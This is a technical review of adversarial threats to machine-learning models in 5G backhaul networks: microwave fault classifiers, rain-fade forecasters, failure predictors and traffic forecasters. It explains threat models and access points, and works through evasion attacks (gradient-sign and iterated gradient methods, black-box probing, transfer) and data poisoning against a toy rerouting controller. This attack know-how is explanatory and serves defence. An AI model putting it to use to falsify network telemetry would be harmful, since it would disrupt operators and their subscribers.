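# Security of AI models in 5G backhaul: adversarial inputs, corrupted data and the defences against them

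## What 5G backhaul is and what AI models do in it

Backhaul is the part of a mobile network that carries traffic between cell sites and the operator's core, the central systems that check subscribers' identities and connect them to the internet. In 5G, these links are mostly optical fibre and point-to-point microwave radio. The equipment at each end reports telemetry such as received power, error counts, byte counters and alarms. Engineers used to read this telemetry themselves, but researchers and manufacturers now also pass it to machine-learning models that diagnose faults, predict failures, forecast traffic and propose or choose routes. Falsified telemetry can cause such a model to send a repair crew to the wrong site or move traffic off a healthy link.

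### From cell site to core

A radio unit turns the signal an antenna receives from a phone into digital samples, and further processing turns the samples into data packets. 5G lets an operator divide that processing among the radio unit, a distributed unit nearby and a central unit deeper in the network. Fronthaul connects the radio unit to the distributed unit, midhaul connects the distributed unit to the central unit, and backhaul connects the central unit to the core. Many sites do all the processing at the foot of the mast, so their backhaul begins at the site. Fronthaul carries almost raw radio samples and tolerates only a fraction of a millisecond of delay, whereas backhaul carries ordinary packets, which a network can send by another route if one exists.

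A remote site often reaches the core through the links of other sites, so one failure can cut off several sites. Where a second path exists, a controller (software that sets the network's routes and capacities) can shift traffic onto it. Microwave and fibre links should both remain common, as Ericsson (2025), which sells microwave equipment, forecast a 49 to 51 split between them for 2030.

### Why microwave fades and fibre breaks

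Raindrops absorb and scatter microwaves. Engineers measure the loss as attenuation, the transmitted power minus the received power in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. Precipitation is the dominant weather effect at nearly all the frequencies in use, except in a band near 60 GHz where oxygen absorbs the signal (Kadota, Jacoby and colleagues, *Switching in the Rain*, 2022). A storm reaches neighbouring links together or in quick succession. Wind is a smaller problem. It can move a tower slightly, which can make a narrow beam miss its target (Ericsson, *Microwave Outlook*, 2026).

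A fading link usually slows down before it fails, because its radios switch to a simpler modulation, a way of encoding bits that works with a weaker signal. On the links that Kadota and colleagues modelled, capacity is 225 megabits per second at full signal strength. It falls in steps once received power drops below −54 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), reaching 45 megabits per second below −74 dBm. If errors still persist, the standard definition classes the link as unavailable after ten consecutive seconds in which at least 30% of the data blocks contain errors, in either direction.

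Rain does not affect the signal in a fibre, so a fibre path is a good alternative for traffic during a storm. Fibre links degrade or fail when excavators cut cables, connectors get dirty, or lasers and amplifiers age. A cut removes all the capacity at once until a crew repairs it, whereas a rain fade on a radio link develops over minutes and passes by itself.

### Models, features and training

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its inputs are called features, such as the lowest received power in the past 15 minutes. During training, software adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match known answers, called labels, as closely as possible. Inference is the later use of the trained model on new data. A classifier outputs a category, such as "interference", and a forecaster outputs a future value, such as the attenuation 50 seconds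 from now.

Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, a survey of performance prediction in mobile networks, write the general case as

ŷ(t+τ) = f_θ(x_t, x_(t−1), …, x_(t−k)).

Here x_t stands for the features at time t, k for how far back the model's input reaches, θ for the parameters and ŷ for the output. The model estimates the network's present state when τ = 0 and forecasts its future state when τ is above 0. False data can enter this formula through x while the model is in use, or through the training data that determine θ.

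Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Researchers therefore also report precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases the model catches). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A perfect score is 1.

### Finding the cause of a microwave failure

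The right response to a microwave link failure depends on the cause, but different causes produce similar symptoms. In *Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning for Failure Identification in Microwave Networks*, Musumeci, Magni and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to identify the cause, using field data from 10,841 links in a working network between November 2017 and May 2019. The management system recorded data for each link every 15 minutes. The model's input is a 45-minute window that ends with an outage, summarised in 35 features. Five describe how engineers configured the link, six count seconds with errors, and 24 give the highest and lowest power sent and received at both ends.

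Two experts spent about two weeks labelling each of 2,513 windows with one of six causes. The table gives the usual remedy for each cause and the F1 score of the best classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

| Cause | What happens on the link | Usual remedy | Labelled windows | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fading | Rain, snow, fog or a new obstacle weakens the signal | Normally no repair; the radios lower the modulation | 284 | 0.85 |
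| Extra attenuation | Power stays far too low, e.g. from a misaligned antenna or water in the waveguide | Remote or on-site intervention | 581 | 0.91 |
| Interference | Another transmission arrives on the same frequency | Turn off the interfering link or change its frequency | 49 | 0.89 |
| Low margin | Engineers chose unsuitable settings | Remote reconfiguration | 190 | 0.78 |
| Self-interference | The link's own signal reflects into its receiver | On-site replacement of parts | 187 | 0.97 |
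| Hardware failure | No evident propagation problem, or several causes at once | Further troubleshooting | 1,222 | 0.98 |

The random forest classified 469 of 503 test windows correctly, or 93%. Always answering "hardware failure" would be right about 49% of the time, so the model has clearly learned something. But the 93% may somewhat overstate its accuracy on new outages, because two windows from the same outage can overlap by half an hour, and such windows may have been split between the training and test data.

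The type of error matters more to an operator than the total. In five test windows, the classifier misclassified extra attenuation, which needs an engineer, as deep fading, which normally doesn't. An attacker who wanted to prolong an outage would try to cause this error.

The random forest still reached about 91% when trained on only about 630 labelled windows, and adding thousands of automatically labelled windows made it slightly worse. A small number of expert labels therefore determines most of the model's behaviour, and Musumeci and colleagues assume that all of them are correct. They discard windows in which the management system lost contact with the equipment, but this check confirms only that a reading arrived.

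Researchers have trained related classifiers for fibre, including some that look for attacks on the optical signal itself.

### Forecasting a fade and rerouting before it arrives

Kadota and colleagues tried to act before an outage rather than diagnose it afterwards, using data that Ericsson had collected in 2015 from 17 backhaul links in Gothenburg, between 0.6 and 5.9 kilometres long. Their forecaster is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. It takes the attenuation on all 17 links over the past two minutes, in readings ten seconds apart, and predicts the attenuation on each link over the next 50 seconds. Since rain moves across a city, a rise on one link helps to predict a rise on the next. The typical error (root mean square) stayed below 0.4 dB, and 95% of the forecasts for 50 seconds ahead were within 1.5 dB. The thresholds at which the radios step down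 are 2 to 6 dB apart, so errors of that size change the predicted capacity mainly when a link is already close to a threshold.

The rest of the system turns forecasts into routes. It converts predicted attenuation into predicted received power and then into predicted capacity. An optimiser compares plans for the coming steps and picks the one that admits the most traffic while sharing it fairly among base stations. The controller carries out the first step of the plan, and ten seconds later the calculation starts again with new readings. If the plan keeps the same routes for the next step, the traffic on each link has to satisfy

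flow at time t ≤ min(c_t, ĉ_(t+1)),

where c_t is the present capacity and ĉ_(t+1) the capacity forecast for the next step.

Under this constraint, a forecast that is too low immediately cuts the permitted traffic, even on a healthy link. A forecast that is too high cannot raise traffic above the present capacity, but it can leave the controller unable to reroute. Base stations switch to new routes at slightly different moments, so old and new flows briefly share links. The controller may therefore reroute only if every link has at least 5% of its capacity free. When capacity turns out lower than forecast, the controller may need to reroute but no longer have that reserve.

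Kadota and colleagues tested their method in simulation, with no live traffic. They replayed a recorded rain event, set transmit power 10 dB lower than in the data to make the test harder, and kept demand constant at every site. Averaged over the event, their method admitted between 1.7% and 15.5% more traffic than algorithms that react only to current conditions, depending on the forecast length and the algorithm compared. The improvement of "more than 200%" in the abstract is the largest gain for any one base station at any one moment.

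The study also tested the effect of forecast errors in an artificial network of three nodes. Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 dB lowered the average share of admitted traffic from 0.479 to 0.450, a loss of about 6%. This is reassuring about noise but is little guide to the effect of an attack, because the simulated errors were independent across links and over time, while an attacker who falsifies readings can push several links in the same direction for as long as they like.

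### Predicting tomorrow's failures

Fifty seconds of warning is enough to move traffic but not to send a technician. *A Generalized Transformer-based Radio Link Failure Prediction Framework in 5G RANs* (Hasan, Trappenberg and Haque, 2024) presents GenTrap, a model that predicts link failures a day ahead. RAN stands for radio access network, but the links studied connect radio sites to one another and to the core, so they function as backhaul. The data come from the Turkish operator Turkcell and cover a rural and an urban network in 2019 and 2020.

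GenTrap takes five days of daily link statistics, such as error counts and available time, and temperature, humidity, precipitation and other readings from up to three nearby weather stations. One part of the model learns how to combine the stations' readings, and another, a transformer, learns which of the past days matter most. The model then outputs the probability that the link will fail the next day. Hasan and colleagues leave the response to the operator, who could inspect the link or prepare another route for critical services.

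The reported F1 score is 0.93 for the rural network and 0.79 for the urban one, well above earlier models on the same data. These figures average the score for failures with the score for non-failures. Because failures make up only 0.3% of the rural data and 0.06% of the urban data, a model scores almost 1 on the non-failures. The averages therefore imply a score on failures of about 0.86 for the rural network and roughly 0.58 for the urban one. The urban average also ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 between test periods. An operator using the model in a city would have to expect missed failures and false alarms even without an attacker, which makes errors caused by an attacker harder to notice.

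Models can also predict failures from equipment alarms. Lateano, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Failure Prediction in Microwave Networks based on Equipment Alarms*, used seven days of alarms from 1,025 links of a national microwave network. They report accuracy above 95% for predictions up to an hour ahead, falling by about 20% for each further 24 hours. Here too, accuracy overstates the model's performance, because nearly 94% of the 15-minute windows contained no failure. When the model first had to forecast the alarms two minutes ahead, it detected 82% of the failures.

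### Forecasting traffic

While the models described so far predict the state of a link, a traffic forecaster predicts the load that the link will have to carry. It uses past traffic volumes from byte counters, often with the hour and the day of the week, to predict the volume over the next minutes, hours or days. Mehrnia and colleagues describe how network software can use such forecasts to reroute traffic, reserve capacity or refuse new connections before congestion starts. They cover mobile networks in general, and there is less evidence for backhaul in particular. Kadota and colleagues, for instance, held demand constant and left changing traffic to future work.

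Mehrnia and colleagues argue for keeping the forecaster separate from the software that acts on its output, partly because operators can then check a forecast and reuse it for several purposes. Checking forecasts can improve security, but a false forecast that passes the check reaches every system that uses it. Mehrnia and colleagues also favour forecasts that include a range of uncertainty, so that a controller can act more cautiously when the range is wide.

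### Advice and automatic action

The harm a wrong output can do depends on what checks it before it affects the network. Musumeci and colleagues gave their classifier a job that experts do offline, about once a day. An engineer reads the suggested cause, can compare it with the logs and then picks a remedy. A wrong answer may lead to a wasted site visit or delay a repair, but it does not reconfigure anything by itself. Some later diagnosis models also flag uncertain cases. In the Gothenburg design, the controller acts every ten seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each decision.

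Backhaul radios have long changed their modulation automatically, and Kadota and colleagues cite a product from the Japanese manufacturer NEC that monitors a whole network and reacts when weather degrades it. Using a learned forecast to guide these automatic responses is new, and engineers have been slow to accept it. *On Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Failure Identification in Microwave Networks* (Ayoub, Musumeci and Tornatore, 2022) notes that practitioners often distrust models whose reasoning they cannot inspect, even though the study's classifiers were right about 94% of the time.

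Evidence of what operators run today is sparse and comes largely from vendors. Ericsson's *Microwave Outlook* (2025) describes O2 Telefónica Germany as looking into AI for managing its microwave links, which shows interest but not a system in service. Ericsson also lists the main remedies for poorly performing sites. Most of them, such as replacing faulty units and cables, realigning antennas or clearing obstructions, need a person on site, so a model can only recommend them. Software could carry out remote capacity upgrades and configuration changes alone.

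Ericsson's Transport Automation Controller reportedly goes further. According to an undated article on the trade site Teleinfotoday, it observes the transport network, predicts problems with machine learning and acts through "intelligent automation". This is the manufacturer's description, and it doesn't show how many operators let the product act without approval. Mehrnia and colleagues still list the gap between offline tests and live integration among the field's unsolved problems. On this evidence, the safer assumption is that most networks in 2026 use learned models to advise operators rather than to reroute traffic automatically, which manufacturers offer and researchers simulate.

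### An example with two routes

A small invented case makes the later arguments easier to follow. A cell site has a microwave link to the core and also a longer fibre route. The microwave link is the normal choice because its delay is lower. Every few seconds a model computes a score from three readings:

score = 0.8 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + 0.3 x₃ − 1.

The reading x₁ is the attenuation on the microwave link, x₂ is the number of recent seconds with errors, and x₃ is the rainfall at a nearby weather station. Each is scaled so that 0 is normal for a dry day and 1 is typical of heavy rain. Training on past storms produced the three weights and the constant. The controller moves the site's traffic to fibre when the score exceeds zero, without needing an engineer's approval.

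On a dry day, all three readings are near 0, so the score is about −1 and the traffic stays on microwave. In light rain, readings of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 give a score of 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 1 = −0.25, and the traffic stays on microwave. In a storm, readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72 + 0.35 + 0.24 − 1 = 0.31, and the controller switches the traffic to fibre.

If the model's score is too high, traffic takes the longer route unnecessarily and crowds out other sites that depend on the same fibre. If the score is too low, traffic stays on a link that is about to fade, and users lose their connections. The controller uses only the sign of the score, so a reading that raises it from −0.01 to 0.01 reroutes as much traffic as a much larger rise caused by heavy rain.

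## Who could attack these models, and through which access points

In the two-route example, a score on the wrong side of zero could come from a broken sensor, an unusual storm or an attacker who wants to move the traffic. A threat model describes the attacker's goals and knowledge, and what they can reach and change. Calling a model secure means little without a threat model, because someone who can rewrite the training data can defeat a model that no subscriber could influence.

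### Goals, knowledge and power

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *AI/ML specific Threat Modeling in Mobile Networks* (Kumar, 2024), a master's thesis written with Nokia, adapts an earlier version of these categories to models in base stations. The categories also suit backhaul, where an attacker may want to degrade a model until engineers stop trusting it, make it give a particular wrong output (such as "deep fading" when an antenna is misaligned, so that nobody sends a crew), or extract information about the model or its training data.

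White-box attackers know the algorithm, its parameters and how the operator has deployed it, while black-box attackers know almost none of this. Partial knowledge is easy to get. For instance, Musumeci and colleagues published the features of their microwave failure classifier. The parameters of an operator's own model are much harder to get. According to *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples* (Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an attacker would first have to gain access to the network components that hold them, by eavesdropping or by intercepting traffic between those components.

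Kumar treats control over training data, live data, the model and its source code as separate capabilities, along with the ability to see the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker who can read every power measurement in a network but change none of them could still use the readings and the model's outputs to train a copy and practise attacks on it.

Whether attackers work for the operator is a poor guide to how well they know the model. Kumar counts only the operator's employees as insiders, so a developer at the equipment manufacturer is an outsider, even though that developer may know the model better than anyone at the operator.

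### Attacks, faults and jamming

A failing power sensor and an attacker can both produce false readings, but only the attacker can time them deliberately and adapt when an engineer intervenes. A fault can still happen to cause exactly the error an attacker would want, so the engineer may not be able to tell from the readings alone which occurred.

An attack on a link is also different from an attack on a model. Someone who jams a microwave link by transmitting on its frequency is attacking the link. If the classifier then outputs "interference" and the controller moves the traffic to fibre, both have worked properly. An attack on the model makes its output wrong for the true state of the network, for instance by making a healthy link look faded.

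Zolotukhin and colleagues expect most over-the-air attacks on models in mobile networks to lower data rates, as jamming does. Someone who only wants to take one site offline can cut its cable. Attacking the model makes more sense for someone who wants to prolong an outage by causing a wrong diagnosis, or to move traffic on links they cannot reach themselves.

A model can also cause harm while working correctly. In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) describe a phone reporting a false position to a model that allocates transmission power. The model allocates power correctly for that position, and other users get worse service. Making the model more robust would not help, because the error is in the data. The operator would have to check the reported position.

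### Six access points

The table lists six access points, from least to most privileged. In each row, the attacker has only the access listed.

| Access point | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription | Their own traffic, and so the byte counters along its path | Signal power, link errors, weather data, stored records |
| Transmitter or obstacle near a microwave link | The real received power and error counts on that link | Weather data, stored records, readings from distant links |
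| Unprotected link | Unprotected messages that cross the link, including telemetry | Messages with cryptographic protection against changes; telemetry that takes another path |
| Router or microwave unit | Every reading that the unit reports, and how it forwards traffic | Readings from other units, including the far end of the link |
| Telemetry or training store | Past and present readings from many links, and labels | The true state of the links, and copies kept elsewhere |
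| Supplier | The model, its code or the equipment's software before delivery | Live readings, unless the supplier's product also handles them |

### A subscriber with a phone

Apruzzese and colleagues call their attacker "myopic" because they see only their own devices. The attacker wants to harm the companies that run the 5G infrastructure. They know some of the features that a model uses, but they don't know the model or its training data and never see its output. They fully control their own phones and can change anything from how an app is used to how the hardware behaves. They cannot alter data once the network has recorded it.

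The attacker also gets almost no useful feedback. The network combines the model's output with other information before it acts, and the service the attacker then receives depends partly on other users' traffic. The attacker can therefore only guess which change might cause trouble.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that guessing can still be worthwhile for an attacker, because subscriptions are cheap, one person can connect many devices, and a 5G operator may owe a penalty when service to an individual customer falls below the agreed quality. They consider the attack viable only where a network uses machine learning, is open to the public and guarantees service quality to individual customers. They tested six prototypes built from public data, since no 5G equipment with machine learning was available for this kind of research. Several telecom companies told them that the attacks were feasible.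 However, none of the prototypes diagnoses backhaul links or forecasts their traffic.

Backhaul only partly meets the conditions, because any subscriber can send traffic across it but the public has no access to its equipment. The threat to a given model therefore depends on whether a subscriber's behaviour affects its features. The microwave fault classifier, the attenuation forecaster and the failure predictor GenTrap rely on link settings, signal power, error statistics and weather, which nobody can change by using a phone. One of the six prototypes in *Wild Networks* was protected in the same way. The inputs that mattered to it came from inside the network, and every attack on it failed.

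Traffic-forecasting models are more exposed, because their main input is the traffic itself. A phone that steadily transfers 45 megabits per second takes up a fifth of the capacity of one of the 225-megabit links that Kadota and colleagues modelled, but less than 0.5% of a 10-gigabit fibre link. The extra traffic is real, so a forecast that includes it is correct. An attacker can cause an error by keeping up the traffic until the model predicts it, then stopping. The operator may then reserve capacity that nobody uses, possibly leaving less for another site. The attacker has to pay for all this data, and the operator can limit how much one subscriber sends.

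### What physics prevents

An attacker who changes real events has less freedom than one who edits a model's inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues express the difference in two conditions. Let r be the raw measurements, φ(r) the features that software computes from them, and f the model. Someone who can edit the features directly needs a change δ for which

f(φ(r) + δ) ≠ f(φ(r)).

Someone who can change only the events behind the measurements needs

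f(φ(r + δ)) ≠ f(φ(r)).

In both cases the correct answer must stay the same, because otherwise a changed output would not be an error. In the second condition, δ passes through the physical world and the operator's software before it reaches the model, so the attacker cannot set each feature separately, and one change often alters several features.

The storm in the two-route example has a score of 0.31. An attacker who can edit the attenuation reading only has to lower it from 0.9 to 0.5. The score then falls to −0.01, and the traffic stays on a link that is about to fail.

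An attacker with a transmitter can't reduce the attenuation that rain causes, but could make it look lower by sending extra power into the receiver, if the receiver's meter counts all the power that arrives. However, a transmission as strong as the link's own signal raises the power reading by only 3 dB and already makes most of the data unreadable. If the attenuation reading falls to 0.5 while the error reading doubles from 0.7 to 1.4, the score is 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.24 − 1 = 0.34, and the controller still moves the traffic to fibre.

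Causing a needless switch on a dry day is no easier. With the other readings at 0, interference would have to push the error reading above 2, nearly three times its level in the storm. At that level, the microwave link really is failing and fibre is the better route.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes further limits on an attacker who reaches the model by radio. The attacker's receiver is in a different place from the target's, so it picks up a different signal and cannot record the model's exact inputs. The attacker also cannot see the model's output, which stays inside the network, and can change the input only by adding a transmission to those already in the air. This is harder still with microwave backhaul, because a dish receives mainly from the direction it points.

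An attacker who can falsify the weather readings that GenTrap uses can change a feature directly, without touching the operator's equipment. In the light rain of the two-route example, the score was −0.25, and raising the rainfall reading from 0.5 to 1.34 would push it just above zero and move the traffic to fibre. A feature's weight in the model limits what an attacker can achieve through that feature alone. In the storm, even a rainfall reading of 0 would only lower the score to 0.07, and the traffic would still go to fibre.

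Physical limits make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Much of the research on adversarial inputs is about finding the smallest change that fools a model, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that real attackers can use any change their resources allow.

### Links without encryption

Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages on a link, and authentication lets the receiver detect altered messages. If a link lacks both, someone with access to it can read and replace telemetry in transit. Kumar's threat model excludes this case because it assumes the channels between components are secure.

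Some operators' backhaul has not met that assumption. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Look Up*, pointed a consumer satellite dish in San Diego at 39 geostationary satellites, which mobile operators use to connect remote cell sites. About half of the satellite links carried readable internet traffic, including T-Mobile backhaul traffic with the contents of calls and text messages. A nine-hour recording contained the phone numbers of 2,711 users. Backhaul traffic from AT&T Mexico included signalling messages and secret keys. The equipment costs about 600 dollars.

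T-Mobile turned on encryption after the researchers reported the problem, and a new scan confirmed the fix. The problem affected only a fairly small number of remote towers, according to the project page *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

The study points to a risk for backhaul models but doesn't demonstrate an attack on them. The researchers only listened, and they could receive only signals travelling from the core towards the cell sites, while a site's own telemetry travels the other way. An attacker who can read a message also can't always alter it undetected. T-Mobile's calls and texts, for example, passed through a security layer with its encryption switched off, but such a layer can still detect changes.

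In one of the smaller cases, a customer of KPU Telecommunications, an Alaskan operator, had a satellite link used only when the main link was down. The satellite link's traffic was partly readable because an encrypted tunnel unexpectedly ended at the satellite modem. If other backup links have similar gaps, an attacker who causes a needless reroute could move traffic onto a path where they can read it.

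### Routers, radios and trust inside the network

Encryption between sites does not help once an attacker controls the equipment at one end, because that equipment will encrypt and authenticate false readings like any others. On a microwave link, an attacker who controls only the receiving radio can falsify the reported attenuation in one direction. False traffic volumes are harder to hide because the unit at the far end keeps its own count.

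The evidence on how well equipment inside an operator's network resists intruders comes from the mobile core. In *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search seven open-source programs that run 4G and 5G cores. The agents found 84 previously unknown flaws, 47 of them in 5G software, and developers have confirmed 83. The flaws occur because the software trusts messages from other parts of the core without checking them properly. In 31 cases, it used a piece of information without checking that the message contained it. Other flaws let an attacker crash a component by using up its resources.

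The most serious flaw lets an attacker divert a subscriber's outgoing traffic to themselves, because the core accepts a second forwarding rule with the same identifier as the subscriber's own. Lin and colleagues also confirmed the flaw on two commercial 5G cores, working with a vendor in its laboratory.

To use any of these flaws, an attacker must first reach an internal connection of the core. Misconfigured cloud servers can expose one to the internet. An ordinary phone with a valid SIM card can also reach one by hiding control messages in its data traffic, if the network fails to filter them out. Lin and colleagues found this second route feasible against five of the seven programs. An attacker with only a subscription, the least privileged access point in the table, can therefore sometimes gain much deeper access.

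When Help Net Security published *An AI tool found 84 flaws in 5G network software*, developers had fixed 58 of the confirmed flaws, while 23 had an official vulnerability number but no fix. Lin told the publication that the three flaws confirmed on commercial cores were a small sample and that the researchers had not examined the commercial code directly.

None of the 84 flaws is in a backhaul router, a microwave unit or a machine-learning model. The attack doesn't falsify backhaul telemetry either, because the diverted traffic has already crossed the backhaul when the core sends it to the attacker. Trusting internal messages may also be a weakness in the backhaul. A controller that accepts any reading from inside the network would have this weakness, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

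### Stored data and suppliers

An attacker who can write to the telemetry store can change readings from many links at once and make them agree with one another. With access to the training store, they can also rewrite past readings and labels. The classifier of Musumeci and colleagues depends on few expert labels, so even a modest number of false ones could matter.

Researchers disagree about whether corrupting training data requires this much access. Zolotukhin and colleagues think it can work only if the operator's data processing has a major flaw, such as training on data from an untrusted source. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker's own traffic can end up in the training data without any break-in, because operators have to retrain their models on recent traffic. For backhaul, the answer depends on the model. A traffic forecaster that learns from byte counters takes in data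 from every subscriber, whereas a failure classifier trained with expert labels does not.

Suppliers can change a model before the operator receives it. In Kumar's analysis, an outsider might tamper with an open-source library the model depends on, or a developer might plant a hidden trigger so that the model works normally until it receives a chosen input. The operator's access controls would not prevent either attack. Suppliers normally have no control over live telemetry, but some, such as Ericsson with its microwave radios and controller, sell both the equipment that produces it and the software that acts on it, so an intruder at such a company might reach both.

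None of these studies reports an attack on a machine-learning model in a working backhaul network. Apruzzese and colleagues attacked prototypes, Lin and colleagues attacked test and laboratory systems, and Zhang and colleagues only listened. An attack could be hard to recognise because existing models already miss many failures without any interference. The most privileged attackers may not need to target the model, since anyone who controls a router can drop or misdirect its traffic directly. Falsifying the router's telemetry is more useful to someone who wants to affect other parts of the network or make the damage look like the result of bad weather.

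## Adversarial inputs at run time

An adversarial input is data deliberately altered at run time so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The attack, also called evasion, does not change the training data or the model's parameters. An attacker who can change the model's input readings must choose carefully which ones to change and by how much. Random changes are inefficient because their effects on the output partly cancel out.

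### The worst change within a budget

A loss function L measures how wrong an output is. For a forecast in decibels it is often the squared error, so an error of 3 dB gives a loss of 9. For a classifier, the loss is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct class. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

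maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the genuine input, y the correct answer, δ the attacker's change and ε the perturbation budget. The bars denote the size of δ. Under the maximum norm, this is the largest change to any single feature, so the attacker may change every feature by up to ε.

Some researchers turn the problem round. Usama, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*, define an adversarial input by the smallest δ that makes a classifier output a chosen class t:

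minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_θ(x + δ) = t.

This version measures how close a model is to an error, while the version with a budget measures how much harm a limited attacker can do. An operator can derive the budget from its threat model, for example by setting ε to the largest false change that would pass its data checks.

In the two-route example, suppose the attacker can change each scaled reading by 0.1. The score then moves by at most

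0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16.

Readings of 0.6 for attenuation, 0.5 for errors and 0.5 for rainfall give a score of −0.12, and the traffic stays on microwave. If the attacker raises each reading by 0.1, the score becomes 0.04 and the controller moves the traffic to fibre. If attenuation starts at 0.5 instead, the score is −0.20. The same attack raises it only to −0.04, so the traffic stays on microwave.

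This attacker can push any score between −0.16 and 0.16 past zero. The dry day (−1) and the storm (0.31) fall outside that range, so the attacker has to wait for weather that brings the score near zero. An attacker who can alter only the attenuation reading moves the score by 0.08, and one who can alter only the weather data moves it by 0.03, so neither could push a score of −0.12 past zero.

### Following the gradient

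The weights of the two-route model show directly which way to push each reading. A neural network has no such simple list of weights, so an attacker who knows its parameters computes the gradient instead. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The fast gradient sign method, which Usama and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

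x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y)).

The symbol ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each slope. Every feature therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. When the correct decision is to stay on microwave, a higher score raises the loss, so all three slopes are positive and the method adds 0.1 to each reading, as in the attack just worked out by hand. Because the score is a weighted sum, its slopes are the same everywhere, and no other change within the budget can raise the loss more.

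In a neural network, the slopes change as the input changes, so one long step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Suppose that changing a reading by d changes the loss by d − 10d². At d = 0 the slope is positive, so the one-step method with ε = 0.1 jumps to d = 0.1, where the loss has risen by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Two steps of 0.025 reach d = 0.05, where the loss has risen by 0.025, the most it can rise.

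The iterated method, usually called projected gradient descent, takes such short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x_k), y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its genuine value. A model that withstands the one-step method may still fail against the iterated one. Researchers still build on both methods. For example, Tahenni, Ouameur and colleagues (2026) use them to define an attack on a proposed kind of 6G network in which AI models interpret the context of messages.

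Plain noise moves the score less than these optimised methods do. If each reading in the two-route example changes by an independent random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the score typically moves by about 0.06, compared with 0.16 for an optimised change, and a score of −0.12 crosses zero about once in 90 tries. If the controller computes a score every five seconds, that happens about every seven and a half minutes, so noise could cause an occasional needless switch but could not keep the traffic on the wrong route.

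The gap between the effect of an attack and that of random noise widens with the number of features. In a weighted sum of 30 equally important readings, the best attack moves the score more than nine times as far as noise of the same size typically does. Testing a model only with noise can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

### Without access to the model

An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can sometimes work them out by trial. Someone who could submit readings to the two-route model and see the score could raise x₁ by 0.1, see the score rise by 0.08, and work out that the weight is 0.8. Two more trials would reveal the other weights. An attacker who could see only the chosen route would need longer, because they would have to search for the readings at which the route changes. A subscriber might notice a change of route from the added delay on the longer fibre path,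 although other people's traffic also changes the delay.

An attacker can also prepare adversarial inputs without contacting the target model, by training a substitute model on similar data and computing the inputs against that. Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so some of these inputs often work on the target too.

Usama and colleagues attacked a simulated radio link whose transmitter and receiver are neural networks. They took 200 alterations they had computed that succeeded against one such system and applied them to another that keeps learning from feedback. The test lasted 600 rounds of communication, with the attack between rounds 200 and 400. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and recovered afterwards. However, the two systems had the same basic architecture, so the attacker had a better starting point than "no knowledge of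 the model" suggests.

An attacker on backhaul would probably have a worse substitute model. Musumeci and colleagues published their classifier's features, but data from a rival network would reflect different equipment, climate and link lengths. Their best classifier is a random forest, which has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps. An attacker could compute alterations on a neural network and hope they transfer to the forest, but Usama and colleagues did not test transfer between such different models.

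### When the output is a forecast

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, whereas every forecast is slightly wrong even without an attacker. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, therefore define evasion of a forecaster as pushing its prediction as far as possible above or below the true value. To decide when an attack has succeeded, a threat model also needs a tolerance τ:

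|f_θ(x + δ) − y| > τ.

How much error is tolerable depends on what the forecast controls. In Kadota and colleagues' Gothenburg design, an error of 0.5 dB usually changes nothing, but an error of 5 dB often changes the predicted capacity.

Forecasts that are too high disrupt traffic differently from forecasts that are too low. An attacker who wants one of these effects can make the forecast as high or as low as possible. This doesn't require knowing the correct value y, which is still in the future at the time of the attack.

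Forecasting models also use a false reading more than once. In the Gothenburg model, each reading stays in the two-minute input window for about a dozen forecasts.

Legashev and colleagues tested a one-step gradient attack on data from a simulated radio access network. The simulation has one base station 15 metres above a street in central Boston, transmitting at 28 GHz, and produced 105,842 usable records of the signal at different positions. A linear model uses features such as distance, angle of arrival and received power to predict path loss, the attenuation between the base station and a phone. The attack raised the model's mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40 and lowered R², the share of the variation in path loss that the model explains, from 0.80 to 0.72.

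The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) grew from about 6.2 to 7.2 dB. This 1 dB increase could reflect a larger shift in the predictions themselves. If the attack raised every prediction by the same amount, as happens when someone pushes a linear model in one direction, and if the original errors averaged out to zero, the shift was about 3.6 dB. An error of that size could cross a capacity threshold on the links that Kadota and colleagues modelled.

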